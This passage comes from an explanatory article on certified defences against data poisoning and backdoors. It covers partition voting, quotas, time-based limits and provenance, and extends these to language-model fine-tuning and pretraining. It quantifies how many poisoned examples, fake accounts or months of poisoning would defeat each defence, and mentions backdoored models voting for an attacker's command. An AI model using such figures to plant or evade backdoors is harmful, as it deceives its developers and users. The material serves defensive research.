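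To protect the door system against all 60 poisoned photographs, the developer would need a gap of at least 120 votes, and so at least 120 models. Each model would train on fewer than two photographs of the average employee, which is probably too few to learn a face.

### Certified results and lost accuracy

The table shows Levine and Feizi's results on three standard image datasets. The last column gives the number of images an attacker could add to the training data with Levine and Feizi still able to certify correct answers for half of the test set.

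| Dataset | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Certified for half the test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

A certificate can never exceed about half the number of models, so a large one requires many models, which leaves each with less data. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 models to 250 made the vote less accurate and the typical certificate smaller. Even with 50 models, the typical certificate covered only nine pictures, and the vote was only 70% accurate, compared with about 95% for the undefended network in Huang and colleagues' tests.

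The results are much better if the attacker can only change labels, as when crowd workers label pictures that the developer has collected. Every model can then learn features from all the pictures without using the labels, and only the labels need to be divided among the models. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 89%, and half of the test pictures had certificates against 392 changed labels. This version gives no guarantee against a contributor who also supplies pictures. *Deep Partition Aggregation* assumes that one bad label can flip a model's vote, while *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) uses information about the models to calculate the worst case.

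Wang and Feizi tested the voting method on a larger problem, using ImageNet's 1.28 million training pictures, each reduced in size. A single network was 52.5% accurate, a vote among three was 35.9% accurate, and a vote among 16 was 18.3% accurate. Even a vote among 16 can certify an answer against no more than eight poisoned pictures. Accuracy fell much less, from 97.0% with one network to 83.2% with 16, on an easier test that counted an answer as correct if the right label was among the top 100 of 1,000. Voting may therefore suit tasks with a few broad categories better than those with many similar ones.

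Each model had less to learn, so Wang and Feizi made the networks narrower, and training all 16 took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 for the single network. Classifying pictures, however, took about six to eight times as long as with the single network.

### Stronger certificates from the same data

*Deep Partition Aggregation* assumes that every poisoned example takes a vote away from the winner. In *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022), each example goes to several models, and the total number of models rises by the same factor. An example can still affect only $1/k$ of the votes, where $k$ is the number of models before the increase. But the models it reaches usually disagree, which limits the damage.

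Suppose an example reaches 16 models, of which ten vote for the winner, four for the runner-up and two for other labels. If the attacker gets all 16 to vote for the runner-up, the gap narrows by $10 \times 2 + 2 \times 1 = 22$ votes, instead of the 32 the older method assumes. On CIFAR-10, with each example going to 32 models, the newer method raised the share of test images certified against ten poisoned training images from 46.4% to 50.3%. Accuracy stayed at about 70%, but the developer had to train 1,600 models instead of 50.

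*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) uses the votes for losing labels. After the first count, every model chooses between the top two labels. If the five models that voted for other names in the door example all prefer the real name, the count becomes 40 to 10. The certificate can't rely on this wider gap alone, because an attacker might also keep the real name out of the second round or get a third name into it. Even so, adding a run-off to the 2022 method increased the certified share by up to 4.7 percentage points on CIFAR-10. The original method with a run-off sometimes beat the 2022 method with about a thirty-second of the training.

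These gains are modest, and there may be a limit to what better voting can achieve. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposes that if a task needs $n$ clean examples, no defence can tolerate more than roughly $N/n$ poisoned ones in a training set of $N$. The reasoning is that at this level, a random sample just large enough to learn the task would be expected to contain some poison. If the door system needed 20 photographs of each of its 500 employees, $n$ would be 10,000, and the limit would be on the order of ten poisoned photographs among 100,000.

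The conjecture has been proved only for some simple problems, and it gives a rate of growth, not an exact number. It also assumes an attacker who knows how the clean data are distributed and can remove examples as well as add them. If it is right, the best way to get stronger certificates is to make each model need less data to learn. Better random alterations of the training pictures alone doubled the certified robustness of the original method on CIFAR-10 and tripled it on traffic signs, without reducing accuracy.

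### Protection beyond the certificate

The certificate assumes that one poisoned example can take over a model, but most real backdoors need more. Wang and Feizi tested this with mislabelled ImageNet pictures that had a black square in the middle. With 32 poisoned pictures, the attack succeeded 70% of the time against a single model and 23% against 16 voting models, though no certificate covered that many poisoned pictures. With 128, the rates were 95% and 84%, and with 384 the vote made almost no difference.

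The benefit of voting lasted much longer against a one-pixel trigger. With 1,281 poisoned pictures, the attack succeeded 67% of the time against a single network and 2% of the time against seven voting models.

The likely reason is that splitting the data also splits up the poisoned pictures. Each of the 16 models was trained on about two of the 32. That was the same share of its training data as in the full set, but too few for most of the models to learn the trigger. This fits other evidence that the number of poisoned examples often matters more than their share of the data.

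### Counting contributors instead of examples

In the original method, one contributor's 60 photographs would end up in about 35 of the 50 parts, enough to win almost any vote. If the developer instead assigns photographs by the contributor's identity, all 60 go to the same part and can change only one vote. The same proof then applies to contributors instead of examples, so a vote of 35 to 10 is safe against any 12 contributors, however much data each one supplies.

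This works only if contributors supply similar kinds of data. If employees send in only photographs of themselves, just one of the 50 models will be trained on photographs of a given employee, and the other 49 cannot vote for that name. One very large contributor would also make the parts very unequal in size.

Fake accounts are a more serious weakness, because the certificate counts accounts, not people. If each account lands in a random part and supplies enough poison to take over that part's model, an attacker would need roughly 20 accounts, on average, to overturn the vote of 35 to 10. Getting that many accounts is hard if the developer has signed contracts with known companies, but easy if anybody can register with an email address.

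*Contributor-Aware Defenses Against Adversarial Backdoor Attacks* (Dawson, Umer and Polikar, 2022) tested a simpler version with five contributors and one model for each. Each model learned from one contributor's labels and everyone's pictures, and a method for combining unreliable opinions produced the final answer. Each attacker supplied 10% of the data, all of it mislabelled and marked with a trigger. With one attacker on CIFAR-10, an ordinary network classified 12% of triggered pictures correctly, compared with 93% for the five models together. With three attackers, the five models were still about 93% accurate for every trigger.

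Three attackers out of five could not win because they had different triggers and different target labels, so each trigger affected only one model. Three attackers who agreed on a trigger would control a majority of the models, but Dawson and colleagues did not test that. Their method also has no certificate, and one would be hard to prove because every contributor's pictures reach every model, even though the labels do not.

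### Quotas

A quota is easier to adopt, because the developer can still train a single model. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov suggest that developers measure how much poison their training can withstand, then use quotas and more reliable sources to keep the amount an attacker could add below that level. Data collectors may already set quotas to stop one source from dominating the dataset.

If each contributor may supply at most $q$ examples and the attacker has $A$ accounts, the attacker's budget is $b = qA$ examples. With a quota of 20 photographs, the attacker on the door system would need three accounts to submit 60. If the developer also chose training settings that raised the number of photographs needed to between 180 and 300, the attacker would need 9 to 15 accounts. A quota therefore adds more protection when new accounts are expensive or the model already resists small amounts of poison.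 It also excludes useful data from honest contributors who have more than $q$ examples to offer.

For web text, the developer has to decide who counts as a contributor. A limit on pages from each site would restrict somebody who fills their own site with poison. It would do little against the comment attack that Graf and colleagues simulated, because each comment would count towards the limit for the site where it appeared. It would also do little against someone who buys expired domains, because they would look like many publishers.

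### Limits based on time

An attacker can create more accounts but can't publish data at an earlier date. Wang and Feizi, in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (2023), therefore measure an attack by time instead of by the number of poisoned examples. An attack's *earliness* is how long before the end of data collection it began, and its *duration* is the time between the first and last poisoned examples.

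One defence trains a new model in each period, such as a month, on data from the last $n$ periods. The latest $k$ models then vote. An attack that lasts $\tau$ periods can affect at most $\tau + n - 1$ of them, however many examples it adds. If 24 models, each trained on a single month, give 18 votes to one answer and 3 to the runner-up, an attack lasting seven months could at worst switch seven votes. The first answer would still win, 11 to 10.

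Wang and Feizi tested the method on 191,939 news headlines from 2012 to 2017, sorted into 41 categories. A single model trained on the latest month was 54% accurate. Voting among 24 monthly models was only slightly less accurate, and a sizeable share of the answers were certified against attacks lasting up to six to nine months. Developers who already retrain every month would need almost no extra training, since they can keep the old models.

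Old models can be out of date, though. For world news, accuracy was 59% when a model trained on the latest month of data, but 26% when it trained on the latest twelve months. For travel, accuracy rose from 52% to 62% with the longer period.

The guarantee also depends on accurate dates. A website's owner can put any date on a page, so the date a crawler first saw the page is safer. But the crawl date doesn't protect against split-view poisoning, because the dataset still lists an address under its original date after the picture there changes. The developer would have to check a content hash or date the new file separately.

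An attacker could also spread poison over several years. The defence does not prevent this, but it forces the attacker to start early and gives the developer more time to notice.

### What provenance records can show

Quotas, votes by contributor and time-based limits all require the developer to know where each example came from. A provenance record typically shows who supplied the example, when it arrived and what has happened to it since. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026), a survey of web security and language models, recommends using cryptographic signatures together with such records. A signature lets the developer check that a file came from the holder of a particular key and hasn't changed since the holder signed it.

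Neither a signature nor a record can show that the data is harmless. A dishonest supplier can sign a poisoned dataset, and an attacker with 20 accounts can keep a complete record for each one. For a web page, the record usually identifies the site but not the person who left a comment on it.

Records can still help a developer interpret suspicious data. If nearly all of Khaddaj and colleagues' cats in hats had come from one new account, for example, a developer would have had a reason to investigate. After an attack, the developer could remove everything from that account and retrain. The records should stay outside the text the model learns from, so that they don't become triggers.

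US and allied agencies recommended in May 2025 that organisations track where their data come from and use digital signatures to authenticate changes. NIST's 2025 taxonomy includes voting among several models as a form of robust training, and also recommends provenance and integrity checks. These checks help against someone who tampers with data after collection, but much less against a contributor whose data were poisoned from the start.

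### Certificates for language models

A vote works best when there are few possible answers. Two language models can give equally good replies in different words, so a vote on whole replies may have no clear winner. The models can vote on one token at a time instead, but each token depends on the ones before it, so an attacker who changes the first token may change everything that follows.

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) separates two guarantees. *Stability* means the attacker cannot change the output at all. *Validity* means the attacker cannot produce a particular harmful output, which matters more for a backdoor and is often easier to prove. Suppose 50 models vote on the next token. The leading token gets 35 votes, the runner-up gets 10, the other five votes are scattered, and the harmful token gets none. Thirteen poisoned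 examples could change the winner, but the attacker would need 18 to make the harmful token win.

In their largest test, an agent had to choose the right software tool for a request. They divided 50,000 fine-tuning examples into 500 parts and fine-tuned a copy of a one-billion-parameter Olmo model on each. To change the agent's choice of tool for the median request, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data. The models' vote was right 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. Running the 500 models one after another on a single graphics processor increased the response time from 0.3 seconds to 150 seconds, though running them in parallel would avoid most of the delay.

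Longer text was harder to protect. In preference training with 20 models, an ordinary vote certified an average of about six tokens as stable against one poisoned example, and less than one token against nine. The certificates for harmful text were better, ruling out the continuation of a given unsafe reply for an average of eight or nine tokens against nine poisoned examples. When an actual attack poisoned 10% of the preference data to promote particular subjects, the vote reduced the attack's success rate from 49% to 6% in the worst case.

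All these models started from the same pretrained model, so the certificates cover only poison in the fine-tuning or preference data. If the pretrained model already had a backdoor, every copy could inherit it and they might all vote for the attacker's command. The method therefore seems most useful to a developer who trusts the base model but buys fine-tuning data from many suppliers. Ghitu and Wicker list triggered backdoors among the threats that still need work.

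To cover pretraining, the developer would have to pretrain every voting model separately. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* reports backdoors from 250 documents, and a certificate against 250 poisoned documents requires at least 500 models that all agree. Splitting 10 trillion tokens among 500 models leaves 20 billion for each. At the common rate of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with one billion parameters, which would be much weaker than the 500-billion-parameter model the developer could train on the whole collection.

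If the lethal dose conjecture extends to language models, a better voting scheme would not solve this problem. A frontier model may need most of its training data to reach its full ability, which would make $N/n$ close to one. It may need far less data to learn some individual decisions, such as refusing to run a script from an unknown server, so the limit for those could be higher.

Pretraining a small number of separate models might still be worthwhile, even without a useful certificate. If it takes about 250 poisoned documents to backdoor each model, an attacker would need up to about 4,000 to backdoor all of 16 models, or around three million attempts at Graf and colleagues' inclusion rate. Each model would have 625 billion training tokens, enough for about 31 billion parameters at the same ratio of tokens to parameters. The developer would give up much capability for this protection,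 which remains untested in pretraining.
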